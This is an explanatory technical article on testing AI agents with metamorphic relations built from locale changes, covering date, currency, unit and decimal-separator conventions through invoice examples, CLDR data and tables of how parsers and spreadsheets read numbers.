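# Locale, unit and format changes as metamorphic tests for AI agents

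## Background: agents, metamorphic relations and locales

A locale test checks whether an AI agent still does a task correctly when the conventions around the task change but the quantities do not. The tester changes the language, number format, date format, currency or unit of measurement, runs the agent again and compares the two results. The method combines two practices from ordinary software engineering. Metamorphic testing compares related runs of a program, so that nobody has to work out the right answer to each one. Locale switching runs a program under the settings of another country or language to see what breaks.

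### The invoice

Suppose a company receives an invoice for 1,234.56 euros, due on 3 April 2027. It asks an agent to enter the invoice in its ledger and schedule the payment for the due date. The invoice could arrive in one of two forms.

| | US conventions | German conventions | Canonical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Amount due: €1,234.56 | Rechnungsbetrag: 1.234,56 € | EUR 1234.56 |
| Due date | Due date: 04/03/2027 | Fällig am: 03.04.2027 | 2027-04-03 |

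In the German form, the comma and the point are swapped and the euro sign follows the number. *Number, currency, and unit formatting*, a guide from the web standards consortium W3C, covers both differences. The day also comes before the month, as in most of Europe. According to W3C's *Date formats*, only the United States, and sometimes Canada, puts the month first and the year last.

The last column gives the canonical values, with each quantity in one fixed notation for comparison. The amount carries a three-letter ISO 4217 currency code. The date follows ISO 8601, which puts the year first, then the month, then the day. W3C's *Use international date format (ISO)* recommends this format as the one readers everywhere are most likely to understand correctly.

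An agent that reads either date with the day and month in the wrong order gets 4 March. Because that is a valid date, the ledger and the bank's software will accept it, and the supplier will be paid thirty days early.

### Agents, tools and final states

An agent is a language model that acts through tools over several steps to complete a task. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that opens a file or adds a row to a database. The model writes the call as text, and surrounding software executes it and returns the result as text. In the invoice task, the agent might open the document, call the ledger tool with an amount and a date, read the confirmation, call the payment tool and write a short reply to the user. If the agent misreads the document in the first step, the error carries through to all the later steps.

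Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the software around the model the "agent harness" and points out that any test of an agent measures the harness and the model together. This matters for locale tests in particular. The model may read 1.234,56 on an invoice correctly, but the payment will be wrong if the model copies the number unchanged into a payment tool that parses numbers by US rules.

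The environment is everything that the tools can read or change, which in the invoice example means the invoice file, the ledger and the payment system. The final state is what those files, databases and applications contain when the agent stops. The agent's reply may not match it. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by announcing that it has booked the flight, but success depends on whether the database holds a reservation. Similarly, an agent may report that it has scheduled a payment when the payment order has the wrong date, so the checker (the program or model that decides whether the agent succeeded) should look at the ledger row and the payment order.

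### The oracle problem

Every software test needs an oracle, a means of telling a right result from a wrong one. An oracle for one invoice is easy to write. Someone records the expected values, EUR 1234.56 and 2027-04-03, and the checker looks for them. But two hundred office tasks in twenty locales make 4,000 variants, and someone who knows the local conventions would have to write or at least review the expected final state of each.

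For other programs, the right answer may be out of reach because the only practical way to compute it is to run the program under test. Testers use the name "oracle problem" both for this situation and for the one where the answer takes too much work to obtain. Language models make the problem worse. Terragni (2026) argues in *From Untestable to Testable*, an *IEEE Computer* column, that these models' failures can be so sparse and so sensitive to wording that real confidence often takes tests on millions of inputs, far more than people can label. A team that builds on a ready-made model also tends to have no labelled data of its own, since it never needed any for training.

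Metamorphic testing checks a relation between a program's answers, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct answer for any one input. Take a program that computes sines to a hundred digits. Few people could say whether its result for sin(1.234) is right. But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the tester can run the program again on π − 1.234 and compare the two results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault.

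Metamorphic testing goes back to a 1998 technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu, *Metamorphic Testing*. Testers studied failed tests but usually set aside passed ones, though these might still contain information about hidden errors. The report proposed deriving new tests from the passed ones. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a path is the shortest, but if the connections run both ways, the distance from c to a must equal the distance from a to c. In the example, a faulty program gives a plausible distance of 34 from c to a, by way of d and b. Testers can reveal the fault by running the reverse trip, which should also give 34, and separate trips from c to b and from b to a, whose distances should add up to 34.

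The reversal in this example works only if every connection runs both ways. If there are one-way streets, a correct program can fail the test. A tester therefore has to understand the problem well enough to know which relations hold. This takes some care with agents, since a change of currency, for example, should alter some results but not others.

In the vocabulary of later work, a metamorphic relation is a rule for how the result should change, or not change, when the input changes in a known way. Terragni writes it as Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ, meaning that if the inputs stand in relation Rᵢ, the outputs must stand in relation Rₒ. For the sine program, Rᵢ is x₂ = π − x₁ and Rₒ is f(x₂) = f(x₁), where f is the function that the program should compute. The outputs need not be equal for a relation to work as a test. For cosine, with the same Rᵢ, Rₒ is f(x₂) = −f(x₁). *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic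 Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, defines the general form for n ≥ 2 inputs as a subset of Xⁿ × Yⁿ, where X is the set of possible inputs and Y is the set of possible outputs. This subset contains the permitted combinations of inputs and outputs.

The tester picks an original input, transforms it according to the relation, runs the system on both and checks whether the outputs satisfy the relation. For agents, the source run uses the original task and the follow-up run uses the changed version. In the invoice example, the source run could use the US form and the follow-up run the German form. The tester then compares the final states of the two runs. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents under production-like stress, also compares final states.

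A tester has to work out the rule about commas and points only once and can then apply it to any number of invoices. But the verdict is weaker because, as Zheng and colleagues stress, a metamorphic relation is a necessary condition of correctness. Breaking it reveals a fault, but satisfying it proves little. For example, a program that returns zero for every sine satisfies sin(x) = sin(π − x). Similarly, an agent that schedules no payment in either run produces two matching final states, and so does one that pays on 4 March both times. If a trusted answer exists for the source run, the tester should use it as well.

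Metamorphic testing appears to find faults in language models. Terragni and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks from the literature, implemented 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes-2. On average, 18% of the tests broke the relation, and for some relations up to 80% did, though some violations were false alarms. All three models are several generations old and answered questions without using tools, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to today's agents. The study does show that a few dozen relations can replace a very large number of labelled answers.

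### Locales and the CLDR data

A locale is the set of language and regional conventions in force, such as German as used in Germany. A convention is one rule within it, such as the comma as decimal mark. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Locale Data Markup Language (LDML)* (2026), a specification from the body that maintains the standard for encoding the world's scripts, puts it more technically: a locale is an identifier, such as en-US or de-DE, that points to a set of preferences which many people share. The data behind the identifier traditionally cover

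- the writing and reading of dates, times, numbers and currencies;
- measurement units and sort order;
- translated names of languages, countries, scripts and time zones.

Users can override individual locale settings, so someone with a US locale can still use metric units. A tester can likewise change one convention and keep the others fixed.

Number formats depend on region as well as language. A 2019 copy of the Unicode Consortium's data for English as used in Germany has a decimal comma and a grouping point, so an invoice written in English by a Munich firm may correctly show an amount as 1.234,56 euros. Formats also differ among English-speaking countries. The number that an American writes as 1,234,567.89 is written as 12,34,567.89 in Indian English, as W3C shows.

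These data come from a public collection called CLDR. CLDR stood for Common Locale Data Repository until release 49, of 22 October 2026, when the consortium renamed it Common Locale Data & Rules. The Unicode Consortium's *CLDR 49 Release Note* (2026) lists 100 languages with enough data for a complete user interface, 12 with enough for the content of documents and 73 with little more than a language menu requires, not counting regional variants. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode CLDR Project*, all modern operating systems and browsers incorporate CLDR. Applications usually use it indirectly. To format a date, for example, an application calls the operating system, which calls a library that looks up the pattern in CLDR.

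Software can use CLDR to generate variants for locale tests. For example, it can convert the canonical date 2027-04-03 into the form a Polish or Korean reader would expect, without a translator. CLDR is a less complete guide to the formats found in real documents. The Unicode Consortium notes that several forms can be equally valid for one locale. In its German data, for example, a thousand is 1.000 in the ordinary number format and 1000 in the compact one. An agent that handles every CLDR pattern has shown only that it can read documents in standard formats.

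### Testing ordinary software by locale

W3C's *Localization vs. Internationalization* defines internationalisation as designing a product so that it is easy to adapt to other languages and regions, and localisation as adapting it to one particular market. An accounting program is internationalised if it stores amounts as plain numbers, keeps its labels out of the source code and looks up formats in locale data. Giving it German labels and fitting it to German accounting rules is localisation. Locale tests of agents mostly concern internationalisation, because the same agent has to handle invoices from any locale.

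Developers have long tested for this property by running the same program under a different locale. They look for dates that swap day and month, totals that the program can display but not read back, and lists in the wrong order. Good design limits the places where such errors can occur. The Unicode Consortium advises developers to store and exchange language-neutral data and to format it only for the person who will read it. The ledger then holds 1234.56 for everybody, and the program passes the locale to a formatting service as a parameter.

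This makes the tests exact. In JavaScript, formatting the number 1234567.89 for the locale de-DE returns 1.234.567,89, and a developer can compare that string with the expected one character by character. The consortium distributes files of such test cases with its specification. One group, for software that standardises locale identifiers, adds irrelevant fields to other cases to check that the software is not sensitive to them, which is a metamorphic relation although it is not called one.

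### What changes with a language model

An agent that reads an invoice works in the opposite direction. It has to recover locale-neutral values from text that the supplier's software formatted for a human reader, usually without a parameter that specifies the locale.

An agent can also produce different outputs from the same prompt. Zheng and colleagues note that this may happen even when the software always selects the model's most probable next word, because of differences in hardware and implementation. Suppose that an agent succeeds on the invoice three times out of four, in both US and German form, and that the runs are independent. One run of each form will then give one success and one failure in 37.5% of cases (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), even though the locale makes no difference. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence of a locale effect, and the tester needs to run both versions repeatedly.

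The wording of the replies will also differ, even between two successful runs. Comparing final states avoids most of this problem, because a test can check exactly whether a ledger row holds 1234.56.

The main difference from a conventional parser is that a model may infer a convention that nobody declared. A conventional parser with US settings will reject 1.234,56 or misread it in the same way every time. A model can use evidence in the document, such as German labels, the supplier's address, or another date that has only one possible reading, like 28.03.2027. Any evidence of this kind is a locale signal. This ability lets one agent handle invoices from anywhere without configuration, but the inference may rest on the wrong details. *On accessibility of date formats (and superiority of YYYY-MM-DD)*, a blog post, describes how the translation services DeepL and Google Translate seem to choose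 at random between the British and the American reading of a date in running text, and how a leading zero can change the choice. These were informal trials of translation services, and they do not measure how often agents make the same mistake. But a leading zero does not indicate whether the day or the month comes first, so a test that varies only such details can expose a system that responds to them.

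## Which outcomes should stay the same, convert or remain undetermined

A tester has to decide what counts as the same result before comparing an agent's work in two locales. Ledger rows should usually match, but replies to users in different countries perhaps should not, and some documents have no single right result.

### Quantities and their notation

The strings 1,234.56 and 1.234,56 denote the same number, and 5 kilometres is the same distance as 3.107 miles. NIST, the US standards agency, writes the value of a quantity A as A = {A}[A], where {A} is a number and [A] is the unit it is multiplied by. For this distance, {A} is 5 if the unit is the kilometre and 3.107 if it is the mile. A tester can keep the quantity the same while changing either the unit and its number together or only the characters used to write the number.

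Units matter to agents because tools often accept numbers without them. NIST points out that the equation distance = speed × time holds in any units, but the equation between the numbers alone does not. With speed in kilometres per hour, time in seconds and distance in metres, it needs a factor of 1/3.6. An agent that passes 90 and 10 to a calculator without that factor will report 900 metres instead of 250. Amounts of money convert by a fixed factor only within one currency, since the exchange rate between euros and dollars, for example, changes from day to day.

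Canonical values are also useful for exchanging data. W3C recommends sending a price as the value 2000.00 with the currency code EUR, because some readers will take €2,000 to mean two thousand euros and others two euros with too many decimals. LLM studies of dates also use canonical values. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a program to reduce every date to year, month and day and then write it in four formats per language, including Islamic and Chinese lunar calendar dates.

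A canonical value should contain only what the document specifies. The due date on an invoice is a day, without an hour or a time zone, and W3C's *Internationalization Glossary* calls such a value a floating time. If the tester's script stores 3 April 2027 as midnight in Berlin and converts it to universal time, the result is 22:00 on 2 April, and the checker will mark an agent's correct date as wrong.

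### Why a locale test needs a third part

Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* applies metamorphic relations to agents. It defines a task as a description d, an initial state S₀, a set of tools, and a verifier v that examines the initial and final states and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. An Action Metamorphic Relation is a pair (φ, ψ), where φ changes the task description and ψ is the required relation between F and F′, the final states of the source and follow-up runs. For most of Gupta's relations, ψ is the identity, which the paper writes as v(F, S₀) = v(F′, S₀).

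One sample task asks for a meeting called "Review" on 2026-01-01 at 09:00 in an empty calendar. Here φ could rewrite the date as 1 January 2026, and the calendar should end up with the same entry. The pair is enough because only the request contains text that depends on a convention.

In the invoice task, the date and amount are in the file. The request ("enter this invoice and schedule the payment") contains neither, so φ has nothing to change. The same problem arises with another of Gupta's sample tasks, booking the cheapest flight from London to Paris. Suppose the two fares are 1,050 and 980 euros, and the booking site displays them in German format, as 1.050 and 980. An agent that reads the point as a decimal mark will book the more expensive flight because it thinks the fare is about one euro. To create this test, the tester has to alter the flight listing, which is part of S₀. Gupta's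 equation also evaluates both runs against the same S₀, although the follow-up run would now start from a different one.

A locale relation therefore needs a third function, σ, which changes the files, column headers, application settings and display formats in the initial environment. In the full relation (φ, σ, ψ), the source run starts from d and S₀, the follow-up run starts from φ(d) and σ(S₀), and ψ links their results. For the invoice, φ may leave the request unchanged while σ replaces the US form with the German one.

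*LoWAgent* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark close to this, without using the same vocabulary. Agents use a text-based browser to operate six websites in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. Each language version is formally a separate environment, but all versions share one codebase and keep the same booking references, product numbers and ISO dates. The sites store numbers in ASCII digits and display them in the local numerals. Prices appear in the local currency at a fixed rate, and the researchers recomputed every answer that depends on a price. The translated request corresponds to φ(d), the localised site to σ(S₀) and the recomputation to ψ. Because the dates stay in ISO form, the benchmark cannot test whether an agent confuses day and month.

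Definitions that cover only invariance are too narrow for these tests. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) defines a permissible change to a problem as one under which every correct solution stays correct. That suits the paper's material, 19 science problems that models solved in text, with no files or databases to alter. However, it excludes a change from kilometres to miles in the reply, because the old answer would no longer be correct.

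### Comparing the final states

With the triple in hand, the test runs as follows.

1. List the fields of the final state that matter. For each field, note which convention governs it in each run and which rule ψᵢ links the two runs.
2. Apply φ and σ, and confirm that the changed files still express the same quantities.
3. Run the agent on both versions, several times each.
4. Read every field into its canonical value, under the convention that governs that field in that run. Call the results cᵢ for the source run and c′ᵢ for the follow-up run.
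5. Check for each field whether c′ᵢ = ψᵢ(cᵢ).

If a ledger entry is 1,234.56 in the source run, under US conventions, and 1.234,56 in the follow-up run, under German conventions, both convert to the canonical value EUR 1234.56 and the test passes. If the follow-up entry is 1,23, it converts to EUR 1.23, so the canonical values differ and the relation fails.

Testers may skip the second step, which is where many false alarms begin. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni ran the 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2 for *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025). They examined 967 broken relations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. Bad transformations were the most common cause of the rest. For example, one relation requires the same answer after a spelling mistake, but the program that added the mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul", which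 is too garbled to count as the same question. The equivalent in a locale test is a σ that turns "April 3, 2027" into 03/04/2027 in a document with no other clue to its origin. The follow-up file no longer shows which number is the month, so an agent that reads the date as 4 March has not shown a fault.

Locale tests have an advantage over most language tests because software can rewrite a number or date exactly and check the result by converting it back. Translating the surrounding words is less exact.

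### Invariant, converting and undetermined outcomes

*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) states that outputs under a metamorphic relation should "remain invariant, or change predictably". These are the first two classes of outcome. Locale tests also need a third class for inputs that do not determine the answer.

An invariant outcome has the same canonical value in both runs. The amount paid, the day booked and the item chosen should all be invariant. So should the number of payments, since an agent that tries one format, sees an error and tries another may pay twice. Anything the agent had no reason to change should also stay the same. When a task implies that only one thing should change, Monjur and colleagues check for unintended changes elsewhere in the site's state.

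A converting outcome has to change by a known rule. If a user asks how far a warehouse is from the port, the right reply may be 12 km for a user who reads kilometres and 7.5 miles for one who reads miles. The rule ψᵢ divides by 1.609344, apart from rounding. The checker has to test the quantity and the unit separately. If it only converted both replies to metres and treated the outcome as invariant, an agent that answered "12 km" to both users would pass.

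Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, tested only the choice of unit. They showed models an image and a short conversation with clues to the user's country, then asked for a quantity such as a temperature, which was expected in °C for a French user and °F for an American. The models, which included Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and versions of Gemma-4 and Qwen3-VL, answered without tools. After a single clue, the best model of each family named the country correctly about 80% of the time, but the choice of unit improved much more slowly. A model can evidently identify the user's country and still reply in the wrong unit, and a test that checks only the quantity would miss this error.

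An outcome is undetermined if the evidence permits two readings that lead to different results. The date 03/04/2026 on its own could mean 4 March or 3 April, whereas 03/03/2026 is the same day in either order. The evidence includes anything the agent can reach with its tools. If the same folder holds an earlier invoice from the supplier dated 28/02/2026, the agent can open it and see that the supplier writes the day first. Guessing is then a fault, even if the guess is right. If no such evidence is available, the agent should ask the user before it pays.

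A model that isn't told the locale will often choose a default. When Miao and colleagues removed every clue to the user's country and asked models to name it, the models mostly declined to guess, and the country they named most often was the United States. Yet when asked for a measurement, the same models answered mainly in metric units. These defaults are too inconsistent to use for deciding a payment date.

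To score an undetermined case, the tester writes down which final states are acceptable. One is a final state with no payment order and a question to the user that names both dates. Another might be a draft order that the user still has to release. *LoWAgent* sets a precedent for this, since it includes tasks that nobody could complete and counts them as solved only if the agent returns N/A. Questions can be scored against a list of answers. In *Location Not Found* (2026), a set of questions whose answers vary by country, the reference answer to "What is the legal drinking age?", asked in English, is 18, 19, 21. A list would not work for the invoice because the agent cannot pay it on two dates.

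### Hard cases

The parties to one task may all follow different conventions. Suppose a user in Chicago forwards an invoice from Munich, the ledger accepts only ISO dates, and a colleague in London is to get a note about the payment. The same day can then appear as 03.04.2027 on the invoice, 2027-04-03 in the ledger, 03/04/2027 in the note and 04/03/2027 in the reply to the user, and every one of these is correct. A tester who assigned a single locale to the whole run would mark some of them wrong, which is why the procedure above attaches a convention to each field. This also allows narrower tests. If σ changes only the user's settings, from US to British, nothing but the reply should change. (A careful agent might write "3 April 2027" to both people and avoid the problem.)

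Rounding can push a value across a threshold. A 36-foot truck is 36 × 0.3048 = 10.9728 metres long, so it fits in a loading bay for vehicles shorter than 11 metres. NIST's *Guide for the Use of the International System of Units (SI)* uses the same length to explain rounding and converts it to 11.0 metres. The explanation is that "36" could stand for anything from 35.5 to 36.5, an error of up to 1.4%. Rounding to 11 metres would allow an error of 4.5% and lose information, while 11.0 allows 0.45%. That rounding is sensible for a reader, but an agent that rounds before comparing will turn the truck away in the metric run and admit it in the run that uses feet.

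Whether this is a fault depends on the rule for the bay. ASTM, a standards organisation, distinguishes between comparing the unrounded value with the limit and rounding it first, and concludes that the specification must state which method applies. If the rule doesn't specify a method, the outcome is undetermined. If somebody measured the truck only to the nearest foot, it could be as long as 11.13 metres, and arithmetic can't determine whether it is within the limit. A 30-foot truck makes a better test unless the tester wants to study this problem.

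Legal limits raise a related difficulty, because the law usually states them in one unit. If the legal limit for a parcel is 30 kg, 66 pounds is only an approximation. An agent may mention 66 pounds to an American user, but it should accept a parcel of 66.1 pounds, which weighs 29.98 kg. The decision to accept the parcel is an invariant outcome, while the figure in the reply is a converting one. The tester must also make sure that changing the convention does not change which law applies. Switching the interface from English to German does not change the sender's location. If σ also changes the destination, other limits may apply, and the follow-up run is a new task.

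Sometimes any conversion is a mistake. A user may ask the agent to copy a payment clause word for word from a German contract into an email. If the clause contains 1.234,56 € and the agent writes €1,234.56, the amount is still correct, but the agent has failed the task. For such a field, the checker has to compare the copied text character by character with the passage in that run's own file. The copied text should differ between the two runs exactly as σ changed the contract.

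### Whose convention prevails

The document's own convention determines how the agent should read a value. The supplier in Munich meant 3 April by 03.04.2027, whatever the user's settings are. W3C notes that 4/7 can mean 7 April or 4 July, depending on where the data was created. The disagreement is about which convention the agent should use when it writes.

One can argue that the agent works for the user and should write as the user does. W3C's glossary defines a user's "international preferences" as a set of language and formatting choices that software can apply when it presents information to that user. The user also has to check the agent's work, and an American who sees 04.03.2027 in a new row may approve the wrong day. *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in seven languages, takes the user as its starting point. Every task belongs to an invented person, whose locale and circumstances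 determine which dates and currencies are appropriate. (Its authors wrote the tasks separately for each setting, so a German task has no English twin, and the benchmark does not supply the pairs of runs that a metamorphic test needs.)

The argument for keeping the file's existing convention is that other people use the file too. A list with forty German dates and one American date is worse than a list in either convention, because nobody can later tell which entry is different. Import scripts and formulas may also depend on the format. This view fits W3C's advice that publishers who use a local format should declare the locale along with the data. On this view, the convention belongs to the file and stays the same whoever opens it.

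Relying on the user's locale also has a practical problem, because the locale does not always determine the answer. Miao and colleagues left the United Kingdom out of their questions on distance and room size because people there mix metric and imperial units.

A chat reply should follow the user's convention, because the user is its only reader. A value added to an existing text column should follow the file's convention, because mixed formats cause problems for everyone who uses the file. If a spreadsheet stores the cell as a real date, the agent doesn't need to choose a format. It enters the day, and the application displays it in whatever format it has been set to use. An explicit instruction from the user overrides all of this unless the application would then misread the value, in which case the agent should point that out.

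The last case is new text in shared files. Suppose the user in Chicago asks for a summary page in a workbook that belongs to the Munich office. If the task does not indicate who will read the page, a fair test accepts either convention, as long as the agent uses it consistently and a reader can recover every value. A tester who wants a stricter verdict has to specify the reader in the task.

### The invoice, field by field

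The two invoices from the opening example need a change before they can serve as a test. The US form has English labels and the due date 04/03/2027, by which a British supplier would mean 4 March. English labels don't show whether the day or the month comes first. The table of formats in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (2026) lists 3/7/1986 as the English form of 3 July, but an American would read that date as 7 March. The source run would therefore already be an undetermined case. Adding an invoice date of 20 March, written 03/20/2027 on the US form and 20.03.2027 on the German one, fixes this because the US date can only be month first.

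Suppose also that both forms mention a shipping weight of 20 kg. The user wants to know the weight and wants the line with the amount copied exactly into the ledger's notes. The ledger and the bank accept plain numbers and ISO dates. The user has US settings in the source run and German settings in the follow-up run.

| Field | Source run | Follow-up run | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier, invoice number, bank account | as on the invoice | the same | invariant |
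| Ledger: invoice date | 2027-03-20 | 2027-03-20 | invariant |
| Ledger: due date | 2027-04-03 | 2027-04-03 | invariant |
| Ledger: amount | EUR 1234.56 | EUR 1234.56 | invariant |
| Ledger: copied line | Amount due: €1,234.56 | Rechnungsbetrag: 1.234,56 € | converting, as σ changed the invoice |
| Payment order: amount | EUR 1234.56 | EUR 1234.56 | invariant |
| Payment order: date | 2027-04-03 | 2027-04-03 | invariant |
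| New ledger rows and payment orders | one of each | one of each | invariant |
| Other ledger rows, invoice file | untouched | untouched | invariant |
| Reply: amount | €1,234.56 | 1.234,56 € | invariant, in the user's notation |
| Reply: due date | 04/03/2027 | 03.04.2027 | invariant, in the user's notation |
| Reply: shipping weight | 44.1 lb | 20 kg | converting |

An agent that reads the German due date as 4 March breaks the relation in three rows (the two due dates and the payment date). This is a silent error because it produces a plausible but wrong value and no failure message. The weight comparison needs some tolerance, because 44.1 pounds is 20.003 kg.

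No field in the table is undetermined. To create such a case, the tester can write the due date as 03/04/2027 on a form with English labels and remove the invoice date, the address and anything else that points to a country. The due date and the payment date then become undetermined, but the amount does not, because 1,234.56 has both a comma and a point, and the point before the last two digits can only be the decimal mark. An agent that enters the amount, leaves the payment unscheduled and asks about the date has done the task as well as possible.

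### Two blind spots

These comparisons miss an error that the agent makes in both runs. An agent that mistakes the invoice date for the due date will schedule the payment for 20 March in both locales, and every comparison will pass. Gupta's equation between verdicts also misses the error, because two failures give 0 = 0.

Cho and colleagues measured how often models make such consistent mistakes by running metamorphic tests on questions with known answers. In about 27% of their test groups, the relation held although the answer to the original input was wrong. In about 10%, the relation failed and that answer was also wrong. The tests therefore missed nearly three quarters of the wrong answers. The true share may be lower because one of the four tasks, naming the relation between two things in a text, can have several right answers, but the checker accepted only one. In that task, the relation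 held despite a wrong answer in 57% of groups, compared with 21% in question answering. These figures are again for older models that worked without tools. Still, a tester should expect consistent mistakes to be common, which is another reason to check the source run against a trusted answer.

A third version can help when the mistake concerns notation. An agent might read 04/03/2027 on an American invoice as day first and 03/04/2027 on a British one as month first. Both runs then give 4 March, when the correct date is 3 April. If the tester adds a version with the date written as "3 April 2027", the agent will probably read it correctly, and the mismatch will expose the error in the other two. Zheng and colleagues define a metamorphic relation over two or more inputs, so their general definition already allows such groups. A third version won't catch an agent that picks the wrong field,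 because the agent will pick the same field again.

Converting values to a canonical form creates the other blind spot. Suppose a ledger uses US number notation and the agent writes 1.234,56 into it. A checker that reads the whole follow-up state under German conventions will find EUR 1234.56 and report success. But the ledger may treat the entry as text and leave it out of the monthly total, or cut it off at the comma and record EUR 1.23. The more notations a checker accepts, the more of these errors it will miss. Monjur and colleagues convert numerals to a common form before they compare an agent's final answer, which is reasonable when a person will read the answer and Bengali digits are as acceptable as any others. When another program has to use the value, the checker should read the field as that program does. The simplest way is to check whether the ledger's own total has risen by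 1234.56.

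## Decimal and thousands separators

Separators are easy to vary in a test because software can rewrite them exactly. Choosing numbers that will expose a mistake is harder, because an agent can read most formatted numbers correctly without knowing which locale they use.

### The main notations

The Unicode Consortium's number specification for CLDR defines a decimal symbol, which separates the whole part of a number from the fraction, and a group symbol, which separates groups of digits to make large numbers easier to read. Locales differ in both symbols and in the size of the groups.

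| Locale | 1234567.89 in local notation | Decimal symbol | Group symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, United States | 1,234,567.89 | point | comma |
| German, Germany | 1.234.567,89 | comma | point |
| French, France | 1 234 567,89 | comma | space |
| German, Switzerland | 1’234’567.89 | point | apostrophe |
| English, India | 12,34,567.89 | point | comma |

The Swiss symbols come from Android's copy of the CLDR data. In Indian notation, the last group has three digits and the others have two. The Unicode Consortium's *Number and currency patterns* gives the pattern as #,##,##0.###, where 0 stands for a digit that always appears and # for one that appears only when needed. A few locales group digits in fours, as in 1,0000,0000.

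Two details can spoil variants that a tester generates from CLDR. First, some languages put no separator in four-digit numbers. The Unicode Consortium's *Numbering Systems* gives an example with 4720 next to 12 080. In such a language, a test value of 1234 will contain no separator, so a five-digit value is safer. Second, when the separator is a space, it is often a special character that keeps the number on one line. For example, the locale formatting tables for the Dart programming language use a no-break space for Afrikaans. A script that deletes only ordinary spaces will leave this character in place, and the number may still fail to parse.

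### Strings with two readings

In 1.234,56, the comma must be the decimal mark, because the decimal mark comes last when a number has two different marks. In 1.234.567, the points must separate thousands, because a number has only one decimal mark. In 1.23, the point must be a decimal mark, because too few digits follow it to make a group of thousands. But 1.234 is ambiguous, because it is a little over one in American notation and more than a thousand in German notation, while 1,234 is the reverse.

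Where digits come in groups of three, a string is ambiguous if it meets all of these conditions:

- It contains one comma or one point and no other separator.
- Exactly three digits follow the mark.
- One to three digits precede it, and the first of them is not zero.

A tester can search for numbers whose separator could be either a decimal or a thousands mark with the regular expression `^[1-9][0-9]{0,2}[.,][0-9]{3}$`. It excludes 0.234, since a whole number does not start with zero, and 1234.567, since a writer who grouped thousands would also have put a mark after the 1. In locales that group digits by fours, 1,2345 is also ambiguous.

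The two readings always differ by a factor of 1,000. *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* gives the example of 123.456, which becomes wrong by three orders of magnitude if a translator leaves the point unchanged. So if an amount in the follow-up run is exactly a thousand times too large or too small, the agent has probably misread a separator.

Amounts with cents are never ambiguous, so a test that uses only amounts like 1.234,56 can't show whether an agent uses locale signals. Whole amounts, item counts, weights in kilograms to the nearest gram and fuel prices with three decimals are better test values.

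The rest of a document often shows whether a separator marks decimals or thousands. For example, an invoice might list two items at 1.234 and 765,50 and a total of 1.999,50. The other two amounts have decimal commas, so the point in 1.234 must separate thousands, and the sum confirms it (1234 + 765.50 = 1999.50). If the tester removes the second item and the total, the meaning of 1.234 may become ambiguous.

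The sender's country doesn't reliably indicate which decimal separator a document uses. Some CLDR data use a decimal comma for English in Germany. But according to the Unicode Consortium's *Number Symbols*, a guide for the people who supply the data, English in countries where it is not the main language often follows British or American formats. So a quantity of 1.234 kg on an English packing list from Munich is ambiguous even to a reader who knows where the list comes from.

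### Parsers, shell tools and spreadsheets

A tool may misread or reject a number that the agent understood correctly. The table shows how four common tools treat the same strings. Python's `float` is a strict parser that either converts text to a number or raises an error. The shell tool gawk processes columns of text. The last column follows the Unicode Consortium's advice for parsing user input leniently.

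| Text | Intended value | Python's `float` | gawk, default settings | Excel, US settings | Lenient parser, German settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1234.56 | 1234.56 | 1234.56 | 1234.56 | 1234.56 | 123456 |
| 1,234.56 | 1234.56 | error | 1 | 1234.56 | 1.23456 |
| 1.234,56 | 1234.56 | error | 1.234 | text | 1234.56 |
| 1 234,56 | 1234.56 | error | 1 | text | 1234.56 |
| 1,234 | 1234 | error | 1 | 1234 | 1.234 |
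| 1.234 | 1234 | 1.234 | 1.234 | 1.234 | 1234 |

Every wrong number in the table is a silent error. The strict parser makes only one, because it rejects whatever it doesn't recognise. An agent that receives an error message can look at the data again and correct the format. *GRASP* (2026), a method by which agents improve themselves by writing reusable instructions, includes an example. An agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b queried a database in which percentages had the form "23,3%" and got the error "Incorrect decimal value". The resulting instruction is to delete the percent sign and replace the comma with a point before converting. This works for 23,3%, but in a column where commas separate thousands, it turns 1,234 into 1.234 without causing an error.

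When gawk misreads a number, it usually does so without reporting an error. *GNU's Locales Can Influence Conversion*, a page of its manual, shows gawk adding 1 to the text 4,321 and getting 5, because it stops reading at the comma. The correct result would be 4322 if the comma separates thousands, or 5.321 if it marks the decimal. In a locale with a decimal comma, gawk can produce 5,321, but only in a special mode or with the option `--use-lc-numeric`. The developers made the decimal point the default in every locale after users in such locales complained that their data contained points. A tester who changes only the machine's locale may therefore find that gawk reads its input as before.

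An agent with a shell can look up the machine's separators by running `locale -ck LC_NUMERIC`, a command given in Oracle's Solaris language guide. But the command doesn't show which separators a data file uses, and according to the same guide, systems in one locale frequently misinterpret data files from another.

The lenient parser accepts any kind of decimal digit, treats the locale's decimal symbol as the decimal mark and ignores the locale's group symbol wherever it appears. With German settings, it reads the German and French strings correctly. But applied literally, these rules turn the plain 1234.56 into 123456, which would be a hundredfold overpayment in a payment order. The Unicode Consortium recommends showing users the parsed value in their own format before the software uses it, especially when the input is ambiguous. An agent can take a similar precaution by reading back the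 value the tool stored.

Spreadsheet imports are harder to classify because one misread number can cause both a visible error and a silent one. When Excel with US settings opens a file containing 1.234,56, it keeps the entry as text, which a person might notice. But the SUM function skips text in a range of cells, so the total comes out too small without any warning.

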